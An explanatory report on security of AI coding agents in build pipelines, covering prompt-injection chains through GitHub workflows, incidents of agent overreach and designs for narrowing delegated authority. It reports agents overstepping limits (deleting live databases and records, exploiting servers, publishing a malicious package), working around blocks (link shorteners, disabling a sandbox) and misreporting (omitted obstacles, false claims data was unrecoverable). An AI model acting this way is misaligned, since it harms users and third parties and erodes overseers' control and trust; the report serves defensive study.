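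According to a summary by the security vendor Lupid, Pillar Security described an attack on the same repository in which the stolen token could start other workflows. One of those workflows had permission to change the project's code. *J* therefore has to include everything that workflows started with the token can do, much as a parent's authority includes what its sub-agents can do.

Novee found similar configurations in more than 100 public repositories, according to SC Media's *AI coding tools vulnerable to malicious GitHub issues*. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (2026) describes a broader search using TaintAWI, a program built to trace text from issues, pull requests and comments through workflows that use agents. TaintAWI flagged 519 possible flaws in 13,392 workflows. The researchers confirmed 496 as exploitable under their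 assumptions about the attacker, or about one for every 27 workflows. Few of the flags were false alarms, but that doesn't show how many flaws TaintAWI missed.

The study describes how an attacker's text can either reach an agent's prompt or influence an agent's output, which a later script then uses. In the Codex case, the text took a less obvious route through a file.

### Two Codex runs in one folder

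OpenAI's repository had a workflow that used two Codex runs in one job to find duplicate issues. The reading run classified the new issue. Because anyone could have written it, OpenAI gave this run strict instructions and, supposedly, no tools. Ordinary code then checked the run's answer. If the answer passed, the labelling run started with a GitHub token to label the issue.

The run that read a stranger's text had no token, and planted text could not affect the program that did the check between the runs. But both runs worked in the same copy of the repository. Codex loads a project's standing instructions from AGENTS.md at the start of every run, and Mynavi News reports that a mistake in the conditions for making files read-only had left this file writable.

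The reading run could therefore put an attacker's instructions in AGENTS.md and still return an acceptable answer. The code checked the answer and found nothing wrong with it. The labelling run then loaded the file as the project's own instructions and could act on them with its token. (Since the reading run could write a file at all, the ban on tools was probably an instruction to the model and not a limit enforced by the harness.)

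The two runs formed a chain, but the workflow started both, so neither was the other's parent. A rule that a sub-agent may never have more authority than its parent therefore wouldn't have applied. In the notation used earlier, the labelling run is a program that acts on a file the reading run can write, so the labelling run's token counts towards the reading run's effective authority.

This chain was also more reliable than most skill chains because the workflow started the labelling run whenever the answer passed, whereas an agent with two skills may never choose the second one. The attacker only needed the reading run to write the file and still give an answer that passed, and the labelling run to follow what it read.

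OpenAI already knew that AGENTS.md could carry someone else's instructions. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a test in which a malicious software library wrote the file during a build, with instructions for Codex to add a five-minute delay to a program and leave the change out of its summary. OpenAI replied that this didn't significantly increase the risk from a compromised library. That is reasonable for a library, which can already run its own code, but not for the duplicate finder, where a stranger who could only post text gained influence over a run that had access to a token.

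OpenAI fixed the workflow by giving each run its own job and its own copy of the repository. It also made the sandbox read-only and added AGENTS.md to the protected files. Underhill reports that OpenAI now documents AGENTS.md as an untrusted input, but that other organizations whose workflows run an agent several times may still be vulnerable. A company that copied OpenAI's earlier design has to separate the jobs itself.

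A file left on a runner normally disappears when the job ends, unless a later step saves it to the repository. According to OpenAI's *Review GitHub pull requests with Codex*, Codex's automatic code reviews take custom rules from AGENTS.md. An altered AGENTS.md that reached the main branch might therefore weaken the reviews that should catch such changes. When agents share files for longer, one agent can rewrite shared instruction files in a way that infects every agent that reads them next, as Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) demonstrated in *Mind Viruses*. The attack needs no network access or compromised tool.

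### Who may start the agent

Two agents can also form a chain when one starts the other with a public comment. Google's repository for its Agent Development Kit, a toolkit for building agents, had an agent that sorted pull requests from the public and a more powerful one that only trusted people could start. In *I'll Just Call You* (Lisichkin, 2026), Pillar Security shows that the sorting agent could be used to attack the powerful one. Planted text led the sorting agent to post a comment that started the powerful agent. GitHub treated the comment as coming from a trusted person because the sorting agent posted from a collaborator's ordinary account (Cyber Security News, 2026).

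Pillar calls this attack the first practical case of one agent exploiting another in a production system. Researchers carried it out against a real repository.

Claude Code's action had a related flaw. RyotaK, a researcher at GMO Flatt Security, found that only one of the action's two modes checked whether a human account had started it. According to The Hacker News (2026), an attacker could take over a vulnerable public repository by opening a single issue. Anthropic's repository for the action used the same workflow, so an attack there could have spread to every project that relied on the action. Anthropic fixed the main flaw within four days of the report in January, added further protections by version 1.0.94, and rated its severity 7.8.

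The missing check wouldn't have helped Google, because its agent was using a human account. A workflow can only distinguish people from agents if the agents have their own accounts, preferably with narrow permissions.

Even when the right person starts the agent, a stranger may control the files it works on. To review a pull request, Claude Code's action downloaded the proposed version of the project, including its list of tool servers, and started every server on the list. Tenable (2026) found that the pull request's author could therefore run a program with access to all the workflow's secrets. The attack didn't require manipulating the model. NVD's *CVE-2026-47751 Detail* lists 1.0.74 as the fixed version and Tenable lists 1.0.78, so 1.0.78 or later is the safer choice.

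Updating the action alone doesn't fix every vulnerability. Microsoft (2026) found that workflow secrets could leak when Claude Code processed untrusted content from GitHub. According to trackr.live's *One GitHub Issue, Production Credentials*, the cause was a file-reading tool that lacked the sandbox around the shell, and the fix came in version 2.1.128 of Claude Code itself. A pipeline that pins the version of either the action or Claude Code can miss fixes to that component.

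### Attacks on Cline and Nx

The compromise of Cline, a coding agent that developers install from the npm package registry, is the clearest reported case of a real attack through an agent in a pipeline. trackr.live, relaying RyotaK's account in The Hacker News, reports that in February 2026 an attacker compromised a workflow that ran Claude Code's action. This led to the theft of a token for publishing Cline, which the attacker used to release version 2.3.0 with an unauthorized agent in it. The release was withdrawn after about eight hours.

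The malicious release was public and is easy to confirm, but the agent's part is less certain because this account is third-hand and doesn't describe what the agent read or which commands it ran. The incident is still important because it followed the path expected from the demonstrations, from a workflow to a credential to other people's computers.

In August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of packages for Nx, a popular build tool. The malware looked for coding agents on developers' computers and tried to use them to search for credentials. It was already running by then, so the agents helped with the search but hadn't let it in. The compromise is evidence of what an attacker can do with an installed agent, but it shouldn't count as an attack on an unattended one.

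### Repairs to the pipeline

Most of the vendors' patches shrank *H*, the set of actions the harness allows. A repository's owner can also shrink *J*, which limits the damage from undiscovered flaws.

The simplest step is to give the agent a read-only token. An agent that sorts issues has to read them but doesn't need permission to change code or start other workflows. Without those permissions, the token stolen from Gemini CLI's job would have been far less useful. But the job still needs a key to call the model, and making the GitHub token read-only doesn't protect that key.

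Labelling an issue requires write access, but a pipeline can give that access to a separate job that contains no agent. The agent's job returns one label from a fixed list, and a short script in the other job applies it. With eight possible labels, the output carries at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits, and the worst a stranger can do through it is get the wrong label applied. A free-text comment can carry much more, and in Google's repository a comment was enough to start another agent. An agent that fixes tests needs to return more than a label, but it can pass its changes to a job that opens a pull request for a person to review.

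Each job also needs a fresh workspace. Underhill advises against sharing writable folders between runs and recommends treating files that a workflow produces as untrusted. This would have broken the chain between the two Codex runs, but it wouldn't have stopped Tenable's attack, in which the dangerous file arrived with the pull request. For a review, the harness should take its settings and standing instructions from the main branch and treat the proposed version only as material to read. Caches need the same care, because a later job may load what an earlier one stored.

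Finally, a person can approve each release. Projects publish releases far less often than agents ask to run commands, so the reviewer is less likely to approve out of habit. But a thief who has the publishing token, as in the Cline case, can bypass the pipeline's approval step and send a release straight to the registry. The token has to stay out of every job that runs an agent, and ideally the registry should accept releases only from the job that a person has approved.

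## Overreach without an attacker

The pipeline attacks all began with text that somebody wrote to mislead an agent. An agent can also exceed its user's intent when nothing it reads is meant to mislead it. A developer who asks for a fix to a failing test hasn't said whether the agent may rewrite the test instead of the code. The agent may mistake the company's live database for a test copy. If the harness blocks a command, the agent may look for another way to get the same result.

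The overreach in these examples comes from a vague request, a mistaken belief about what is allowed, or persistence after a block. Each cause needs a different fix, though one incident can have more than one cause.

### Anthropic's review of its own agents

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, sorts such incidents into four categories. Claude ran commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, worked around restrictions to reach data behind a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in its web-fetching tool.

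Anthropic began reviewing transcripts in July, after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, according to Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*. The review started with cybersecurity tests that were supposed to have no internet access. ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* reports that it later expanded to web search tests on live sites, employees' use of Claude, and training environments with internet access. Anthropic runs its test tasks hundreds or thousands of times, which helps it find rare behaviour.

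Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that most of the behaviour was persistence, meaning that Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping when it couldn't finish a task as given. The article doesn't give the total number of incidents or the exact share that were persistence, so it can't be used to estimate how often Claude oversteps.

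Anthropic describes the real-world impact as minimal. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that the Trump administration then announced that AI companies must notify affected parties and address such incidents.

Anthropic also cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its safeguards reliably catch this behaviour. It dropped some public tests, moved others offline and restricted the fetch tool. When Anthropic tried its new monitoring tools on the reported cases, they blocked every one, but this is a fairly easy test because the tools were built to stop those kinds of behaviour. In the report, Anthropic announced no changes to web access in customer products.

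### A vague request

In one test, Anthropic told Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its cheaper models, to carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was about an unsolved homicide and had a form for tips. Claude submitted a tip in which it claimed to remember someone "matching the description", although the page described no suspect.

The instructions ruled out logging in and sharing personal information, but didn't mention submitting forms. Based on the transcript, Anthropic thinks Claude was producing sample content and not trying to deceive anyone. The instructions depended on Claude knowing not to practise on a real police tip line, as most people would.

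The Philadelphia police department's system marked the tip as spam, so it did little damage. Claude sent the tip on 18 July, but Anthropic didn't find it until 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 8 October. The department called the delay in detecting and reporting the incident unacceptable.

A similar problem arises when a developer asks a coding agent to "set up a GitHub MCP" without naming a package. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (2026) describes a session in which the agent chose an older server from an archived repository over GitHub's own. Security researchers at Glow Labs found that session and examined others in which an agent had installed or suggested an abandoned server. In 98% of them, the agent had apparently taken the server's name from its training data. Glow looked only at sessions involving abandoned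 servers, so the figure doesn't measure how often agents choose them.

An innocent mistake of this kind can also help an attacker later. One of the abandoned servers has a flaw that lets an attacker use planted text to start any program on the developer's machine, and its maintainers won't fix it.

Asking the user a short question would settle many vague requests, but Claude Code's sub-agents can't do that, and in a build pipeline there is nobody to ask. More information doesn't always help either. In another of Glow's sessions, the agent looked up a package, received a notice that it was deprecated, and installed it anyway without telling the user.

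### A mistaken belief about what is allowed

Anthropic gave Claude Haiku 4.5 another task, to fill in a form but stop before the final submission. Claude was following the right rule but submitted the form several times because it wrongly expected the click to open another confirmation page.

A more serious mistake occurred in one of four cybersecurity incidents Anthropic analysed in September 2026. In the exercises, Claude was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, because it could reach the company's systems and the fictional target had the same name. It then downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

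Researchers can test whether a mistaken belief caused an action by correcting the belief and seeing whether the action changes. When Anthropic reran parts of the Opus 4.7 transcript with added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead significantly less often, so its belief about permission had made a real difference to what it did.

The same method gave a different result for Claude Mythos 5, which had published a malicious package to the public Python package registry, where fifteen outside systems installed it. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, but clearer evidence against this didn't change its behavior much. Only unambiguous proof stopped it, so the stated belief looks more like a justification than a cause. Anthropic had accepted such statements in July and later wrote that it shouldn't have. Developers should be similarly cautious when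 an agent explains why it overstepped.

These models were running without their usual cybersecurity safeguards and had instructions to attack something, and Anthropic considers the same behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) still offers a fix that is useful for coding agents. It advises testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", because the second sentence forbids nothing if it turns out to be false. Similarly, "do not change the production database" is safer than "you are connected to a test database".

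### Persistence after a block

In the university case from Anthropic's October report, when a public analysis tool returned an error, Claude Mythos Preview looked for another way to finish, found a flaw in the university's server, and ran its calculations there. Claude Mythos 5 used access tokens that two government sites exposed to visitors, in one case to avoid paying a fee for data.

Anthropic had limited the length of web addresses in some of its fetch tools, partly to block injection attacks. Several models used link shorteners to get around the limit so they could finish their work, which weakened that defence.

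The Cursor agent in Forever Security's October 2026 browser study persisted in a similar way, turning off its sandbox after a command was blocked. The command came from an attacker's page, but Help Net Security reports that nothing on the page told the agent to turn off the sandbox. The article gives no rate for this behaviour.

Gal Weizman of Forever says the company has seen the same behaviour in other research, and that organizations should assume an agent may try to bypass its safeguards. Forever sells monitoring for AI agents, as KIberblick's *Eingebaute Browser in KI-Tools angreifbar* (2026) points out, so it has an interest in this advice. OpenCode's planning-mode fault is independent evidence of the same tendency, because the model reasoned that sub-agents could make the edits it was not allowed to make.

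A coding agent needs some persistence to be useful. If a test fails or a package won't install, the developer wants the agent to try something else. A refusal also reaches the model as text, much like an error message, so the model has to infer whether the action failed or was forbidden.

Training can make a model more likely to overreach. Anthropic says that tasks a model can solve only by cheating, or can easily cheat on, contribute disproportionately to bad behaviour. To test this, it trained a model on 80 such environments from its own collection. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less. The comparison with the earlier version is good evidence that the training caused the change, although a normal training run contains a much smaller share of flawed tasks.

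### The Replit database deletion

The best-known destructive case in ordinary use happened in July 2025. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an application with the coding agent from Replit, a browser-based programming platform. Lemkin had declared a code freeze and told the agent not to make changes without permission. The agent still deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies.

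The agent then told Lemkin that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin recovered it. The agent also wrote that it had panicked after seeing empty query results. That explanation deserves no more trust than Mythos 5's statements about simulations.

The cause is therefore uncertain, but the freeze was only an instruction in the conversation, and the agent still had permission to delete the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologized and announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from production ones. An agent working on the development database could then make the same mistake without destroying live data.

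### What developers measure now

Models have improved since then. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions, such as unauthorized transactions, in realistic browsing and workplace tests. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that the next models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, but in two other tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. A developer who isn't told about an obstacle has no reason to check how the agent got past it. Added instructions in Codex substantially reduced these omissions.

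Failure rates depend heavily on the test. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model failed in 0.8% of cases in one test, compared with 25.0% for Claude Opus 4.5. In a Claude Code test that supplied the beginning of the model's response, Mythos Preview behaved destructively in 18–25% of cases and Claude Opus 4.6 in 40–48%. Both tests show improvement, but neither gives a good estimate of the failure rate in ordinary use.

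When Anthropic monitored actual use, it found that Mythos Preview got around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its responses. A long coding task can take hundreds of responses. If the rate were exactly 0.01% and responses were independent, a task with 200 responses would have about a 2% chance (1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰) of at least one workaround. The measured rate also leaves out any workarounds the monitor didn't detect.

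Overreach can be far more common when the task invites it. The UK AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access and no cybersecurity safeguards. The model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). That is 21%, with a 95% interval of roughly 11% to 35%.

Pre-release tests can also leave out the situation that causes trouble. Anthropic had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its scope, and it had no warning of the incidents from its pre-release checks. In a test of this kind that Anthropic has since added, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

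A model may also behave differently because it suspects a test. Google's *Mirror Dimension for Agents* describes how the Chrome team serves simulated websites at their real addresses to make agents less likely to suspect one. The GPT-6.2 system card, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), reports that Astra showed more signs of knowing it was under evaluation. Such a model might behave better than usual, so the test would understate the risk. But the newer Claude models took harmful actions only after stating that their environment was simulated, so they might behave better on real systems, in which case the test would overstate the risk.

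### Better training or enforced limits

The case for relying on training is that models are improving quickly and no fixed rule can capture what a user meant. A sandbox can't determine whether the developer would accept a rewritten test, but a better model might infer the answer or ask.

The case for enforced limits depends on how much damage a failure could do. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) argues that training and safeguards have made failures less likely, while wider access keeps increasing the damage they could do. The number of failures also depends on the number of tasks. If training cuts the chance of a destructive mistake from 1 in 10,000 tasks to 1 in 100,000, but a company goes from 10,000 tasks a month to 200,000, the expected number of mistakes rises from one a month to two.

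Some overreach comes from the software around the model rather than the model's judgment. ynet's *שלושה מחקרים ישראליים, שורה של מחדלים* reports that the security company NewCore watched two agents from Grok Bot, a product of Elon Musk's AI company, for five days. The agents made 31 unrequested attempts to reach calendars, email, Slack, GitHub and Notion. One employee had turned down four offers of such checks, and the agent had agreed to stop offering, but the attempts resumed the next morning. Grok Bot's servers started the attempts in the background, so a more obedient model might not have prevented them. NewCore's own access controls blocked them. Musk's company added an off switch but left the feature on by default.

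The argument for enforced limits is stronger for actions that nobody can undo. A rate of 1 in 100,000 is excellent for unwanted edits but poor for deleting a company's only copy of its data. The security company Sophos advises assuming that an autonomous agent can reach the whole internet until its containment has been shown to prevent this, which is a sensible assumption for any agent that holds credentials.

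Training still affects how well those limits work, because most of them have gaps. Suppose a harness blocks nine of the ten ways to reach a file. An agent that picks one at random and stops when refused will reach the file one time in ten, while one that keeps trying other ways will reach it every time.

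## Narrowing authority at each hand-off

An agent may also be able to reach a blocked file through a sub-agent. In OpenCode's plan mode, for example, a read-only agent could start a child that edited files. Attenuation closes this gap by allowing each hand-off only to keep or reduce authority. The developer's agent can then start helpers freely, because none of them can do anything the agent can't.

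### The rule and a worked example

Sharma and Shah (2026), in *The Agent Operating System (AOS)*, a proposed architecture for systems of many agents, give four conditions that a child's grant must meet:

- Permissions(child) ⊆ Permissions(parent)
- Scope(child) ⊆ Scope(parent)
- Budget(child) ≤ Remaining budget(parent)
- End time(child) ≤ End time(parent)

Permissions are kinds of action, such as reading, and the scope is what they apply to. Reading one customer's case, for instance, falls within reading all support records. Children that run at the same time share one budget, so if a parent with *B* calls left starts *n* of them,

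Budget(child₁) + … + Budget(childₙ) ≤ *B*.

Suppose the agent fixing the failing test can read the repository, edit one folder, run the tests and make up to 100 tool calls. It starts a researcher that can read the repository and make 20 calls, and a tester that can read it, run the tests and make 30 calls. Both grants are within the parent's limits, and the parent has 100 − 20 − 30 = 50 calls left. It then requests a third child with network access to look up a package's documentation. The harness rejects the request, however few calls the child would use, because the parent has no network access to pass on.

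Only the user can give that permission. Sharma and Shah require a new grant from an independent authority in such cases. Granting it to the child effectively grants it to the parent too, because the parent writes the child's task and can steer what the child does online.

The harness has to check the budget and subtract from it in a single step. Otherwise, if two sub-agents each request 60 calls from a remaining budget of 100, the harness could check both requests before subtracting either and approve 120 calls.

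Comparing lists of permissions isn't quite enough, because a permission can cover more than its name suggests. The tester isn't allowed to edit files, but the tests it runs can edit them unless a sandbox prevents it. The tester still has no more authority than its parent, which can run the same tests, but it has far more than the two permissions on its list. The harness therefore also has to compare sandboxes and refuse to start a child whose sandbox would be weaker than its parent's. OpenClaw's fix for its sandbox escapes covers the simplest case, in which a sandboxed parent starts a child with no sandbox.

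### Checks at the start and at every call

When a sub-agent starts, the harness checks its permissions against the parent agent's. On every later call, the harness checks the proposed action against the sub-agent's permissions. Both checks have to run outside the model, because planted text that misleads the model could otherwise defeat them too.

The capability registry that Cai and colleagues propose combines the two. When a parent starts a sub-agent, the registry records the tools that the sub-agent's role allows and rejects any right the parent doesn't hold. It then fixes the list for the sub-agent's lifetime, so no later message can extend it. A separate component intercepts each call and checks it against the registry. Each right to stop an agent applies to a named agent, and only that agent's parent can hold it.

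Cai and colleagues prove that a sub-agent under the registry can't exceed its registered rights. The proof assumes that every action passes through the check in a form the check can recognize, which is the hard part to ensure in practice. They expect the registry to prevent a sub-agent from stopping a sibling, whatever method it uses. But the check they define looks up the tool, so if the sub-agent's role includes the shell, the check would allow a shell command that kills the sibling's process.

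The registry would also reject a design from OpenCode's tests, in which a controller without a shell gives work to an executor that has one. The independent grant offers a way around this, since the developer's configuration can give the executor its shell without the controller passing on anything it lacks.

*DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that limits both which tools an agent can use and where it can send data. Each grant specifies the agent that holds it, a purpose, the kinds of data the agent may carry, the permitted operations and destinations, and how many further layers of delegation remain. An action has to satisfy every part of the grant. In the paper's example, an agent summarizing a confidential contract delegates the formatting to a worker that may send data only in the reply to the user. A clause planted in the contract instructs the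 worker to send the contract's terms to an outside address. The monitor blocks this because the worker's grant doesn't include that address. It would also stop the worker from creating a sub-agent whose grant included it.

Claude Code's harness already checks every call, but mostly against rules for the session rather than grants for each sub-agent. Anthropic's toolkit for building agents on that harness first runs any hooks the developer has set up. According to Anthropic, a hook can refuse a call, but its approval doesn't override a deny rule. A developer could use a hook to build a small registry if the hook can identify which sub-agent made the call.

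These checks take almost no time. *AgentCap* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026), a system that issues a signed token for each approved action, took a median of about 0.15 milliseconds to verify a chain of three delegations, whereas a model's response usually takes seconds.

### Identity-based and capability-based designs

In an identity-based design, an outside service determines what a caller may do by looking up the caller's account. A sub-agent that uses its parent's account therefore gets its parent's permissions. Giving each sub-agent its own account would fix this, but someone would have to create, limit and delete an account for a sub-agent that may exist for two minutes.

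In a capability-based design, the caller presents a token that carries the permission, as in Hardy's solution to the confused deputy problem. The parent agent can give the researcher sub-agent a token for reading and keep the token for editing.

OAuth, the common standard for letting one program act for a user on another service, has features of both. Its token exchange lets an agent obtain a new token for a child, and that token can list the chain of agents behind it. But *Bounded Agents* (2026) points out that recording this chain doesn't narrow the authority being delegated. The new token can be as broad as the old one unless somebody asks for less. *CAPMAS* (2026) adds that each narrowing requires another exchange with the server that issues tokens.

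Macaroons, a token format from 2014, avoid that exchange. The issuer signs a token using a secret key *k*, and anyone who holds the token can add a restriction, called a caveat, by computing a new signature from the old one:

σ₀ = HMAC(*k*, token identifier)

σᵢ = HMAC(σᵢ₋₁, caveatᵢ)

HMAC is a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The parent adds the caveat "read only" and gives the child the token with only the latest signature. The child can add more caveats, but to remove the parent's it would need the earlier signature, which it can't recover. A service that holds the secret key *k* recomputes the whole chain of signatures and enforces every caveat. Biscuit and UCAN are related formats that use public-key signatures, so a service can verify a token without holding the secret that created it.

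A macaroon can't enforce a shared budget by itself. A parent agent allowed 100 calls could make two copies that each allow 100, and both would have valid signatures. Some program has to keep the running total, so the offline convenience of macaroons is more useful for permissions and expiry dates than for budgets.

Designs also differ in how a service confirms that authority shrank at every step. *InterSAGE* (2026) compares two kinds of token. The first carries rules that the service must re-evaluate at each hop. With the second, which the paper proposes, the service only computes the overlap between sets of permissions. Rules can express finer limits than an overlap, but they are easier to get wrong.

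Capability tokens are easier to narrow than accounts, but a thief can use a stolen one unless the service also checks who is presenting it. Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, built an authorization broker that ties each token to its recipient's identity. In their own test, a stolen token still worked when the attacker could also present the victim's identity. This limit is serious for coding tools because a parent agent and its sub-agents often share one account and may have no separate identities to check. AgentCap and DelegateGuard also record the holder of each grant, so the designs with the most evidence combine capabilities with identity.

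### Requirements that current systems miss

Dantuluri and Sundi checked three popular agent-building toolkits and MCP's authorization rules against eight requirements. They ran LangGraph with a script in place of the model, inspected CrewAI's and AutoGen's code, and read the July 2026 MCP specification.

| Requirement | LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen | MCP authorization |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Authority traceable to a person's grant | No | Partly |
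| Narrowing at each hand-off | No | No |
| Credentials tied to their holder | No | Partly |
| Short-lived credentials | No | Yes |
| Automatic key rotation | No | Partly |
| Revocation that spreads promptly | No | Partly |
| Tamper-evident record of actions | No | No |
| Enforcement outside the model | No | Partly |

The column of "No" entries describes default settings. None of the three toolkits is presented as an authorization system, and a developer can add one. The MCP column is less certain than it looks, because another table in the same paper rates MCP differently on key rotation, revocation and records. Both tables list MCP as not narrowing authority between agents.

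*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Dolabehera Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 89 sources, reached the same conclusion. It rated ten families of mechanism against seven requirements, then applied the requirements to three setups: MCP with OAuth, Amazon's Bedrock Agents service, and a hypothetical workflow between two organizations. None of them narrowed authority at each hand-off. In Bedrock, an agent calls a collaborator using permissions attached to its own role, not a reduced share of what the user delegated.

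A limit on what an agent can learn by combining tools is the least-covered requirement in the survey. No family of mechanisms covers it more than partially, and none of the three setups covers it at all. AgentCap, published after the survey's cutoff, partly addresses this by refusing a token that would complete a forbidden combination, such as access to private data and a channel for sending it out.

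The ratings depend on judgment. Dantuluri and Sundi credit macaroons with tracing authority back to a person's grant, while Surapani and colleagues give capability systems, including macaroons, no credit for attributing an action to the people and agents behind it. Surapani and colleagues' survey is probably more accurate about plain macaroons, since the caveats show how a token was narrowed but not who narrowed it. But the survey also gives capability systems no credit for time limits, although its own text describes macaroons that carry them.

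Neither analysis covered a coding agent's harness. Claude Code only partly meets the narrowing requirement, because its deny rules apply to sub-agents but a sub-agent can still act with fewer approvals than its parent needs.

### Caps on depth, number and spending

Claude Code allows three layers of sub-agents and OpenClaw allows five. The earlier version of OpenClaw that Cai and colleagues tested allowed only one by default, because sub-agents didn't receive the tool for starting other agents.

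Limiting depth alone doesn't limit the number of agents, because a parent can have many children. OpenClaw also caps the number of children per agent, though its separate ACP runtime once failed to pass on this limit and others. In Sharma and Shah's example, the user's original request sets a maximum cost of $2, and an instruction to an agent includes a limit of three on parallel work and a budget of 12,000 tokens.

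A shared budget is a stronger limit than a cap on depth or on children. With three layers of descendants and three children per agent, a parent has 3 + 9 + 27 = 39 descendants. If the parent has 100 calls and each descendant can have as many as its own parent, the whole group can make 4,000 calls. If they share one budget, the group can make only 100. AgentCap's published rule compares each child's budget only with its parent's, so as written it would permit all 4,000. The rule does reduce the remaining depth at every hand-off, which guarantees that each chain ends.

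The number of calls is a poor measure of harm, because publishing a package and reading a file each count as one call. A separate limit for each kind of action works better. AgentCap's example policy for a bank allows one payment per token, and the token expires after 30 seconds. A similar policy for a coding agent could allow hundreds of reads but only one push.

### Revocation and its delays

A user who cancels a task expects everything it started to stop too. DelegateGuard handles this by checking a grant's whole ancestry before each action. If the user has revoked the parent's grant, the child's next action fails, even if the child was queued when the user cancelled.

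This works because every action passes through one monitor. A service that checks tokens offline will accept a revoked token until it expires. If tokens last an hour and the user cancels after ten minutes, a sub-agent could keep acting for another 50 minutes. Sharma and Shah recommend short-lived grants and an online check for high-risk actions, and would have each grant record the longest delay the user can tolerate. On a developer's own computer, the online check adds almost no overhead because the harness already handles every call. The check is harder when a sub-agent presents its token to a package registry or a cloud service.

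Even immediate revocation may not interrupt a command that is already running. Surapani and colleagues include this case in a proposed benchmark. A user allows an hour of database queries but cancels after 45 minutes. The system must refuse a query at minute 50 and deal with any query that was running when the user cancelled. For a coding agent, the harness would have to stop the running process and reject the next call, but stopping the process wouldn't undo what it had already done.

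The registry's fixed rights also prevent the user from tightening a running sub-agent's access. The user would have to stop the sub-agent and start another. A registry that allowed rights to be removed but not added would avoid this problem and keep most of the protection.

Revocation is weaker still when a sub-agent belongs to someone else. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) observe in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* that an organization can control the whole system only while it governs every agent in it. When it doesn't, it depends on agreements with others.

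### Tested systems and untested designs

| Proposal | Evidence |
| --- | --- |
| AgentCap, by Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao | Tests with live models, plus scripted tests of delegation |
| DelegateGuard, by Tran-Truong and colleagues | Tests with live models, plus scripted attacks |
| Broker by Dantuluri and Sundi | Scripted attacks without a live model |
| Registry by Cai and colleagues | A proof, with no reported implementation |
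| Formulas by Sharma and Shah | A design, with no measurements |

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants instructions in an agent's email, banking and other data. Attacks on GPT-4o succeeded in 45.6% of cases without AgentCap and 5.1% with it. For GPT-5.4 the rate fell from 33.2% to zero. AgentDojo's attacks target a single agent, so these results are evidence for checking each call, not for narrowing authority between agents. In separate scripted tests of delegation, AgentCap refused all nine attempts to widen a grant or reuse it in an unrelated session. These tests show that the check runs, but not that every route to a tool goes through it, which was the weak point in OpenClaw.

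DelegateGuard's tests are more relevant to sub-agents. Tran-Truong and colleagues built 45 attacks on workplace tasks, including a code review that handled an unpublished vulnerability. Two open models proposed the attacker's action in 42 and 44 of the attacks, and the monitor blocked it every time. In another study of 90 runs with longer conversations, the leakage rate fell from 84% to 20%, and the agents still completed their tasks.

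This approach can't prevent all leaks. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that a monitor that ignores the content and amount of data can't prevent a leak to a destination that the grant allows and outsiders can observe. If the code reviewer may post public comments, for example, a correct grant doesn't stop it from putting a secret in one. Correctly limited sub-agents can also leak information by combining what each of them holds.

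Dantuluri and Sundi's broker resisted 11 attacks on its design and accepted none of 200,000 forged tokens. The forgery result adds little, since a random guess at a cryptographic signature almost never succeeds. They also report that a compromised sub-agent could reach an average of 1.5 actions out of 8,100, compared with all 8,100 when it inherited its parent's credential. The average is low mostly because they made the tasks small. They haven't released the broker, and they work for a company that sells a related product.

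### Turning a vague task into a grant

All these systems enforce a grant that someone else has written, but the developer's one-line request doesn't name the folder the agent may edit. DelegateGuard relies on a trusted component to turn the request into a grant, using templates for known kinds of task, and would ask the user to confirm any new outside destination. If the template is too broad, the grant will be too, and the monitor will still enforce it.

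A model could write the grant instead. CAPMAS derives permissions from the user's words. Surapani and colleagues warn that this is circular if the model being controlled also writes its own policy, since a manipulated prompt could then obtain extra authority. It would be safer to write the grant from the user's request alone, before the agent reads the issue. However, the grant would then be based on less information about the bug and would probably specify the wrong folder more often.

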